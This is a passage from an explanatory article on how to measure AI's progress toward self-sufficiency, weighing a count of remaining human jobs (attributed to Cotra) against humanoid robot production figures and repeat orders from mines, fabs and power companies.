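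A fall in the last of these numbers would be the most direct sign that AI is nearing self-sufficiency. But nobody has yet done the count Cotra wants, and overlooking even one job, such as one at a distant mine, could make it wrong.

Production figures will be available sooner. If humanoid output keeps doubling every six months, companies will make about 64,000 robots in 2026. That alone would not show that Lee was wrong, because the total would include robots bought by research laboratories as well as factories. Repeat orders from mines, fabs and power companies would be much better evidence, since a company that has already paid to repair its first robots knows whether more are worth buying.
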